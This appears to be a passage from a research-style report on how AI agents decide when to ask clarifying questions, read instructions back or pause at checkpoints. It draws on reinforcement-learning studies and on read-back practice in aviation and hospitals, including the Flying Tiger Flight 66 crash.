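The reward is 0.3 times the gain, which is limited to the range −0.5 to 2. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is about 0.42. If the user just repeats the request and the probability stays at 0.2, the reward is zero.

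The reward for the decision depends on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets the full 0.3 for deciding to ask about an ambiguous request even if its question is vague, so this reward can't teach it what to ask. The gain rewards only questions that the model asks, and the model never asks at first, so the gain can't teach it to start asking. Li and colleagues tested each reward without the other, but always together with the score for a correct answer.

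| Rewards | Answer score | Score when it asked | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With decision | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Without the decision reward, the model still rarely asked, and about twice as many of its attempts at a question failed. Sometimes it wrote a question and then answered it itself. Leaving out the gain had the clearest effect on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which learned to ask about as often as before, but its answers after asking were almost all wrong.

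The full method still asks too often. In 1,000 questions with the same mix, it would ask for clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so most of its requests would be unnecessary. This over-asking isn't inherent in the method, because Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

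The exact scores are also uncertain because each comes from a single training run. The answer score was 0.736 with no decision reward, 0.702 with a reward of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. This erratic pattern suggests that the method is either hard to tune or noisy. These scores differ by up to 0.093, and the only larger gap in the table is between the first and last answer scores.

### Rewarding information about the goal

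Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that use tools. In their June 2026 method, a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, watches an agent serve simulated customers. After each tool result, it can ask the customer something or stay silent. Its reward for a question Q and a reply A is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] ÷ L

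Here x is the conversation so far, G is a written statement of what the customer wants, and L is the length of that statement. Staying silent earns zero reward, and unnecessary questions tend to earn less because they distract the model and lower the probability of G. A single reward therefore covers both when to ask and what to ask.

The researchers trained the small model on customer-service tasks for a shop and tested it on other shop tasks and on airline tasks. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

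| Who asks the questions | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Small model, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Small model, rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Small model, rewarded for information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| Nobody, but the agent knows the full goal | 20% | 16% |

A language model judged how good each question seemed, and training on its ratings made performance on the airline tasks much worse. This is consistent with the concern about rating a reply without considering what follows. The last row shows that this agent had little to gain from asking questions, because it usually failed even when it knew exactly what the customer wanted.

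### CLEAT: comparing asking with carrying on

Information about the user isn't always useful. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't, even if it revealed a strong preference.

This example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, who measure how much a question improves the result. In their October 2026 method, a frozen model lists up to six missing details, such as a budget or a deadline. From the same point in the same conversation, the agent then makes several attempts in which it first asks about one of the details, and others in which it just carries on. The value of asking about detail z at point h is

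g(h, z) = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

If the attempts average 0.8 after asking and 0.6 after continuing without asking, the question is worth 0.2. These comparisons train both the agent and a small controller, which learns to predict g. When deployed, the controller asks about the detail with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

The value of a question changes as the agent improves. When asked for a script to average the numbers in a file, the untrained agent always used the first column. The trained agent wrote a script that let the user choose a column by name, so asking which column the user meant became much less important. Huang and colleagues therefore keep retraining the controller as the agent trains. When they stopped updating it, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

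On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, Qwen3-4B trained with CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The table compares CLEAT with other ways of training the same model. "Details recovered" gives more weight to important details.

| Training | Judged correctly whether to ask | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% |
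| Reward for task results | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Information gain, after Deng and colleagues | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| *CollabLLM* | 67.9% | 56.4% |
| Example conversations | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

Rewarding whole conversations, as *CollabLLM* does, helped only a little, possibly because it credits a question whenever the conversation ends well, even if the agent would have succeeded without asking. But Huang and colleagues used their own adaptations of the rival methods, so the originals might do better. Training on example conversations worked surprisingly well here, although in the CIGAsk experiment it produced a model that never asked.

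The 83.95% is an average over vague and clear instructions, so CLEAT must have done worse than that on the clear ones. It would have been right on about 82% of the clear instructions if half of the instructions were vague, and 77% if four fifths were. An agent that asked about everything would also score well on a test with mostly vague instructions.

CLEAT mainly learns which detail to ask about. The controller's questions all use one template, "Could you tell me" plus the missing detail. The controller can't ask about a detail that isn't on the list, though the agent still can.

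### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because a request is unclear or because the work is hard, and a single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates them by prompting alone, without training. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and it must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. It then gives a separate rating for its confidence in the action. "Find me a shirt" should get a high first rating because it gives no colour or size, even if the shopping website is easy to use.

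Matsnev tested this in June 2026 on shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing a detail. The measure was F1, which combines the share of incomplete tasks that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were justified. F1 on the household tasks, averaged over five models, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

That gain looks smaller when compared with an agent that asks about every task. Such an agent would ask about all the incomplete ones and be justified half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. But F1 penalizes unnecessary questions only lightly, and some models were much more selective than this comparison suggests. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests, but 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked about 11% of the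 incomplete requests, and most of its questions were unjustified.

The extra ratings may also distract the agent. Average success across all tests fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with both ratings. The experiment couldn't test what to ask, because any request for clarification on an incomplete task revealed the full goal.

### Which gains carried over

A method is more useful if the agent still asks well on tasks that it didn't train on.

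| Method | Trained on | Tested without retraining on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Company accounts | Two sets of general-knowledge questions | Asked about 5.6% and 9.4% of them |
| Information gain | Shop customer service | Airline customer service | Success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%, averaged over five agents |
| CLEAT | Travel planning and puzzles | Uncovering a user's intentions | Score rose from 185.5 to 209.2 (not a percentage) |
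| CLEAT | Travel planning and puzzles | Guessing a hidden target | Score rose from 49.1 to 57.7 |

CLEAT has the best evidence of generalizing to new tasks, because its score rose on two kinds of task that were absent from its training. On the guessing task, however, it beat ordinary training on task results by less than three points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The information-gain result is encouraging because the same small model helped five agents, but with only 50 airline tasks, the average gain is fewer than three tasks per agent.

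Li and colleagues also retrained CIGAsk on two other datasets with the same settings and got good results. This shows that the training method works on other data, but not that a model trained on one dataset will ask appropriately on another. They interpret the model's low asking rates on the general-knowledge questions as restraint, but it may be missing most of the ambiguities in one of the two datasets, NQ Open, a collection of real Google searches. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of NQ Open's questions ambiguous, while the model asked for clarification on only 9.4%.

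All the models trained in these studies had 9 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger and may already have learned some of these skills.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want.

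OpenAI (2025) was more specific about questions in the version from a year earlier, giving the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

This is close to the reasoning behind the value of information, but "as appropriate" doesn't specify how serious a mistake has to be before the agent should interrupt the user. The desktop example doesn't help much, because hardly anyone would defend deleting the files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one overall, and likewise criticized many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases.

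### What simulated users teach

CIGAsk, CLEAT and the information-gain method all need a simulated user for training. CLEAT would be very hard to train with real people, because it has to return to the same point in a conversation and try again, and a person would remember the first attempt.

If the simulated user is too helpful, the model learns to ask poor questions. Deng and colleagues found that when the user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the model can earn rewards by asking generic questions. So their simulated user gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. Li and colleagues likewise told GPT-4o, which played the user, to give one fact at a time and to push back if a question was vague.

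A model trained with an unreliable user learns to ask less often. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, the trained model asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions, down from 87%. They checked eight conversations by hand, and the small simulator's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one. In another, the model asked which period the user meant, and the simulator answered with a whole financial year instead of the first two quarters. A model can't learn that a question was good if the reply is wrong. Real users are more reliable than this simulator, but they make mistakes and sometimes have no preference.

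Simulated users also reply immediately and never get tired, so training on them doesn't teach a model when a question is a nuisance. CIGAsk penalises questions about clear requests, but when a request is ambiguous, it adds a reward for a second useful question and another for a third. CLEAT deducts a penalty for a question only if the test sets one, although questions can use up turns the agent needs for its work.

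Developers could penalize the model for every question, and more heavily when the simulated user is busy. They could also have the user reply late, misunderstand or say "I don't mind". A model trained this way might learn to ask only when the answer matters, but these studies didn't test this.

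## Reading an instruction back before acting

Even an agent that asks good questions can only resolve the doubts it has. Reading the instruction back before acting also gives the user a chance to catch a misreading the agent never suspected.

Agents can also involve the user at other points, and the user can catch different mistakes at each. Suppose the agent has cut a logo's width from 200 pixels to 160, and the user types "20% smaller again".

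| Form | What the user sees | Mistakes the user can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How wide should the logo be?" | Misreadings that the agent already suspects |
| Read-back | "I'll change the width from 160 to 128 pixels" | Misreadings, including ones the agent never suspected |
| Preview | The slide as it would look with the smaller logo | Misreadings, and results that match the request but look wrong |
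| Permission prompt | "Allow changes to this slide? Yes / No" | Kinds of action that the user doesn't want at all |
| Checkpoint | A pause after the agent has resized the logo on ten slides | Misreadings and faulty edits, after they have happened |

The permission prompt gives the least protection against interpretation drift. A user who wants a smaller logo will say yes whether the agent is about to make it 128 pixels wide or 120. The prompt is useful instead for stopping an agent from taking actions it has no authority to take.

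A checkpoint comes too late for an email the agent has already sent, but it can reveal errors that a read-back can't. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise three real agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. In one travel-planning task, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. The user would have approved a read-back of "starting on 4 July" and still got the wrong booking.

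Agents can avoid some of these mismatches by building the read-back from the values in the tool call. If the model writes the read-back separately, it can show the user "128 pixels" and then send 120 to the slide editor.

### Repeating the words or stating the result

Suppose the agent replies "20% smaller again, yes?" Users who expect 128 pixels and users who expect 120 will both say yes, because the reply only repeats the instruction. If the agent instead says "I'll set the width to 128 pixels," a user who expects 120 can correct it.

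A read-back is useful only if different interpretations of the instruction would produce different read-backs. These examples compare repeating the user's words with stating the result.

| Instruction | Echo | Read-back that settles the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two days" | "Move it forward two days?" | "I'll move it to Friday 12 June" |
| "Send the report to the team" | "Send it to the team?" | "I'll send it to the eight people in Design" |
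| "Delete the third row" | "Delete row 3?" | "I'll delete Dan's row" |
| "Undo that" | "Undo the last change?" | "I'll put the title back to 800 pixels and leave the logo at 128" |

In each case the agent states the part it had to work out for itself, and the same applies to longer tasks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a bug without realising that the new code has to work with older versions of the program. A programmer would not notice the misunderstanding from the plan "fix the bug, then run the tests", but might from "change the function so that it needs a new setting", because they would see that older code doesn't supply it.

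The user also has to be able to judge the statement. Someone sizing a logo by eye may not know whether 128 pixels is right, and will probably say yes to any plausible number. Including the old width helps a little, because a user who expected the logo to shrink by 40 pixels may notice that going from 160 to 128 removes only 32. For visual work, a preview is usually better than any written statement.

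Some of the experiments with split and changing instructions had a program or a model restate the whole request before the final answer, and the mediator rewrote conversations as a single request. Neither approach tests read-back, because no user could correct the restated request.

### Pilots and controllers

Much of the evidence on read-back comes from aviation. An air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. Researchers call it a read-back error if the pilot repeats something important incorrectly, and a hear-back error if the controller then fails to correct it.

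*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US control centres that handle aircraft between airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) did the same for ten hours of recordings from Kansas City.

| | Instructions | Read-back errors | Errors the controller didn't correct |
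|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

The two error rates, measured 24 years apart, are almost identical. The last column rests on only 36 errors in total, of which controllers missed 5, or about 14%, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 5% and 30%.

Studies of other kinds of air traffic control have reported very different figures. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier research in which airport tower controllers missed 40% of read-back errors. It also cites a study of controllers who guide aircraft towards and away from airports, in which 6% of read-backs contained errors and controllers left 92% of those errors uncorrected.

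That last figure probably depends on what the researchers counted as an error. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges at John F. Kennedy airport in New York and found that pilots often change or omit something without causing trouble. In one exchange, the controller told a pilot to turn right onto taxiway Alfa and stop before taxiway Juliet. The pilot mentioned both taxiways but left out the turn. The controller did not correct this, perhaps because turning right was the obvious way to get there. A researcher who counted every such omission would find many errors and few corrections.

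None of these studies compared flights with and without read-back, so they can't show how many accidents it prevents. They measure how often a read-back exposes a mistake and how often the listener then acts on it. Uncorrected mistakes usually do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 errors that tower controllers miss. This rough estimate assumes that about 1,000 radio frequencies each produce one read-back error an hour, day and night. But it makes sense that most of these errors are harmless, since a pilot may misspeak and then do the right thing.

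Cardosi also found that longer instructions led to more errors. The error rate doubled from 0.7% for instructions with three pieces of information to 1.4% for those with four. Instructions with five or more pieces made up only 4% of the total but produced 26% of the errors, or about one error in every twenty such instructions. Cardosi suggests that controllers split a long message in two. An agent doesn't forget the fifth item in a message as a pilot might, but the user checking its read-back could easily overlook it. It therefore seems best for the agent to state only the one or two values it had to infer.

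Pilots also answered with a different call sign (the name that identifies the aircraft) from the one the controller had used in 29 cases. Controllers corrected only 39% of these discrepancies, compared with 89% of the errors in the instruction itself. A slide agent would make the equivalent mistake if it said "I'll set the partner logo to 128 pixels" when the user meant the company logo. A user concentrating on the number may not notice.

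These findings apply only partly to agents. Eight of the nine errors that Lennertz and colleagues found were wrong radio frequencies, which pilots had presumably misheard or misremembered. Aviation uses standard phrases so that an instruction has only one meaning, and a pilot who repeats the words correctly has therefore usually understood them. A typed instruction, by contrast, reaches an agent intact but can have several meanings. So the pilot error rate of 0.8% is almost no help in estimating how often agents misread people. The share of errors that controllers miss is more relevant, because agents' users also have to watch for rare mistakes.

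### Flying Tiger Line Flight 66

On 19 February 1989, a Boeing 747 carrying cargo from Singapore was approaching Kuala Lumpur. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989*, the controller cleared the crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew took this as "to 400". The captain replied, "Okay, four zero zero", and the controller didn't correct him. The aircraft hit a hill 481 feet above sea level, and all four people on board died. The investigation concluded that the crew's misinterpretation of the clearance was the most probable cause.

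The captain's reply contained the error, so the read-back gave the controller a chance to prevent the crash. But "two four zero zero" ends with "four zero zero", so a controller who expected to hear 2,400 could have taken the reply for a shortened version of the right altitude.

Flight Safety Australia's *Fatal misunderstanding brought down Flying Tiger* (2017) reports that the cockpit recording contains three ways of giving an altitude: "three five zero zero", "three thousand five hundred" and "thirty-five hundred". The standard phrase for this clearance was "Descend and maintain two thousand four hundred feet", in which "two" would not be mistaken for "to".

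The crash had more causes than one missed correction. The crew had trouble understanding the controller's accent, and they could have confused the radio beacon they were flying to with the abbreviation for Kuala Lumpur, since both were "KL". They also failed to react to several automatic warnings to pull up, which Flight Safety Australia attributes to their mistaken belief about where they were. By then they were judging everything else in light of an uncorrected misreading, much as an agent's early guess can shape how it interprets later instructions.

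### Telephoned orders and test results

Hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation. ISMP Canada (2006), a medication safety organisation, describes a misunderstood order for the painkiller fentanyl. The pharmacist called the anaesthetist and learned that the intended order was a drip of 50 to 100 micrograms an hour. The recommended read-back gives the number and then its digits, as in "5,200 micrograms: five, two, zero, zero, micrograms". This example was presumably chosen because "fifty to a hundred" can sound like "fifty-two hundred".

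This appears to conflict with the lesson of Flight 66, where saying the digits one by one contributed to the misunderstanding. The two cases are consistent if the benefit comes from putting the number in a different form. A listener who has confused "to" with "two" will probably make the same mistake when repeating the phrase, but is less likely to do so after converting it. ISMP Canada also recommends checking whether the prescriber means a single dose or a range. This check addresses more than mishearing, because it makes the prescriber clarify something the spoken words may have left open.

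The clearest figures come from laboratories that telephone urgent test results to doctors and nurses. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) had the recipients at three US healthcare organisations repeat each result. This revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), which the callers corrected. Requesting and hearing each read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds, or about three hours in total and six minutes for each error corrected. That is very little time if even one of those errors could have led to the wrong treatment.

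The study had no comparison group. It found errors only through the read-backs, so it can't show how many mistakes both people on the call missed. Like most of the aviation research, it also tested only whether people heard the message correctly. A nurse who repeats "potassium, 6.8" has heard the right number but may not know what to do about it.

Read-back has nevertheless become common in hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*, the main US hospital accreditation body included read-back in its patient-safety goals for 2004. *Critical insights* cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back.

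### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone systems that understand speech distinguish two ways to confirm what a caller said. When someone is booking a flight, a system using explicit confirmation asks "You said Boston?" and waits for a yes. With implicit confirmation, the system includes the city in its next question, such as "Flying to Boston on which day?"

Implicit confirmation saves an exchange whenever the system is right. When it is wrong, the caller has to ignore the question about the day and go back to correct the city. A short "no" may not be enough, since it could refer to Boston or to something else.

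Suppose, using invented numbers, that correcting a wrong city takes one further exchange after an explicit confirmation and three after an implicit one. If the chance that the system has the wrong city is e, explicit confirmation adds 1 + e exchanges on average, and implicit confirmation adds 3 × e. Implicit confirmation is therefore shorter on average when the system is wrong less than half the time.

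This assumes that callers always notice the mistake. A caller who asked for Austin may be thinking about dates and simply answer "Tuesday", which the system will take as acceptance of Boston. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time and callers miss 30% of those errors. Let L be the harm from a missed error, measured in exchanges. The expected burden is

- explicit, if nobody says yes to the wrong city: 1 + 0.1 = 1.1
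- implicit: 0.1 × (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × L) = 0.21 + 0.03 × L

Implicit confirmation is better when L is below about 30. If the system is only searching for flights, a caller who sees the wrong city in the results loses little. If it is about to buy a ticket, L is far above 30 and the system should confirm explicitly. It can confirm each detail implicitly, then ask once about the city, date and price before it pays.

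Agents often confirm implicitly, even when their designers didn't plan it. After resizing the logo, an agent might write "The logo is now 128 pixels wide. Should I shrink the title too?" A user who answers "yes, a bit" has said nothing about the logo, so an agent that treats the answer as approval of 128 pixels may carry a misreading into the next instruction.

### Approving without checking

A read-back prevents a mistake only if the agent has misread the instruction, the read-back exposes the misreading, and the user notices. Let q be the chance of a misreading, s the share of misreadings that the read-back would expose, and n the chance that the user notices one. If a mistake does L units of harm and reading the message takes c units of effort, the read-back is worthwhile when

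q × s × n × L > c

An echo such as "20% smaller again, yes?" has an s of zero, so it is never worth the effort.

Suppose a read-back exposes every misreading and takes the user 0.1 units of effort to read. Suppose also that the user notices 86% of the misreadings, as the controllers did in the two en-route studies combined. Before an irreversible action with a harm of 20, the agent should give a read-back if the chance of a misreading is above 0.1 ÷ (0.86 × 20), or about 0.6%. In the earlier example, answering a question took 1 unit of effort, so the agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong was above 5%. An agent that is 98% sure should therefore read back the instruction but not ask a question.

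For a logo that the user can see and easily change, the harm might be 2, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%. The threshold would be higher in practice, because the user will probably notice the mistake on the slide anyway.

The weak point in this argument is n, which is likely to fall as the number of read-backs grows, because someone who keeps approving correct messages has little reason to keep reading them. The laboratory study found one error for every 28 calls, and the two aviation studies found one for every 130 or so instructions.

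Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and two of those requests concern actions that can't be undone. If the other 98 requests make the user careless, so that the user catches 30% of mistakes instead of 86%, the user will catch only about a third as many mistakes in the two irreversible actions. Asking for approval of everything can therefore leave the user less safe than asking only about those two actions.

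The 86% is also an optimistic starting point. Controllers are trained and have a duty to listen, yet those in towers caught only 60% of errors in the studies Chen and colleagues review. In the experiment on choosing a flat or a smart lock, ordinary people accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged, even when the assistant had asked them no questions. Because those were recommendations, the rate for permission prompts could be higher or lower.

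People also decide how carefully to check based on how hard a task looks. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues expected an agent to need little supervision when adding groceries to a cart, but agents often failed at this task. The researchers warn that impressive benchmark scores could lead people to trust agents too much and stop checking.

Software could do some of the checking. Chen and colleagues designed a system that uses speech recognition to compare each instruction with the pilot's read-back and alert the controller to a mismatch. Retired controllers who advised on the design liked the idea of briefly delaying the alert so the controller could make the correction first. The hard part is deciding which differences matter, since most read-backs differ from the instruction in some way.

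A similar program could compare a user's words with an agent's tool call. It would easily catch an agent that was told "set it to 200" and was about to send 20. It would be less help with relative commands such as "20% smaller again", which the user would still have to check, because neither 128 nor 120 appears in what the user said.

### Where to put checkpoints

On long tasks, an agent can also pause at checkpoints for the user to inspect completed work. At the CHI conference in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented a way to decide when the agent should pause. Their experiment tests checkpoints rather than read-back, because the user inspects completed steps but never sees a statement of how the agent understood the request.

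The study began with eight people who supervised real agents. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people usually checked whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

The model estimates how long this routine will take for each possible placement of the checkpoints. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint is at step j. To keep the formula short, assume that every step is alike:

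- p is the chance that the agent gets a step right.
- c is the time the user needs to check the work at a checkpoint.
- d is the time needed to inspect one step when looking for an error.
- f is the time needed to explain the correction.
- r is the time the agent needs to redo a step.

The expected time from step i to the end of the task is then

T(i, j) = c + p^(j − i) × T*(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + T*(m − 1)]

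The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could occur. T* is the shortest expected time from a given step onwards. The second term covers the case in which all the steps are right and the user continues from j. In the other cases, the user inspects the steps up to the error and explains the correction, and the agent redoes everything from there to the checkpoint. The final T*(m − 1) is needed because the redone steps might also contain errors, so the user has verified only the steps before m. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the best next checkpoint for each step.

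A simpler calculation shows how the value of a checkpoint depends on the agent's error rate. The image-editing task had 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent got each step right 91% of the time. With a checkpoint after step 6, an error in the first half no longer spoils steps 7 to 12, which saves 60 seconds. The chance of such an error is 1 − 0.91⁶, or 43%, so the average saving is about 26 seconds. If the extra check takes 8 seconds, it is well worth making. If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the chance would be 6% and the average saving under 4 seconds, so it would be better to check only at the end.

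### What happened with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. A simulated agent took a fixed time for each step and made errors copied from real agents, such as fetching a tomato when the recipe needed an onion.

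Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The time fell by 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. The reduction depended heavily on where the error was.

| Position of the error | Change in total time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Catching an error quickly saves more work when the error comes early, because more of the later work depends on it. If the first error comes late, there is little to redo, and the earlier checks have only taken up time.

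Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred checkpoints and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. Some said finding an error at the end was confusing because they didn't know where to start looking. Each check was 38% quicker with checkpoints, since there were fewer steps to consider.

The saving in ordinary use is likely to be smaller than 13.54%. Every run in the main comparison seems to have contained an error, though participants also did a separate error-free run so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. The accuracy rates that the researchers put into the model imply that about a third of runs would have no errors, and on those runs checkpoints can only add time. Better agents would make error-free runs more common, although the model would then schedule fewer checks.

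The model also counts the agent's working time as the user's time. Participants spent 78% of each session waiting for the agent, with nothing else to do. Someone who starts a task and goes to a meeting loses no time while the agent redoes six steps, but would if it stopped at step 4 to wait for them. For that person, the annoyance of an interruption may outweigh any saving.

Two of the model's assumptions limit where it applies. The first is that a user who reaches a checkpoint will notice any error there, but people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 sessions with real agents. The second is that all harm can be measured in time, as though the agent could redo any step. If step 5 sends an email, the check has to come before step 5, whatever the expected times are. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for actions that can't be undone.

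They also suggest that agents show the user a plan before starting, because early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal. The experiment didn't test this kind of read-back, which covers the whole task. The reasoning behind the model gives the idea some support, since misreading the goal is the earliest error an agent can make. On the image-editing task, it would waste all 12 steps, or 120 seconds. If the user needs 5 seconds to read the plan and always notices a mistake in it, reading it saves time as long as the agent misreads the goal more than about once in 24 tasks.
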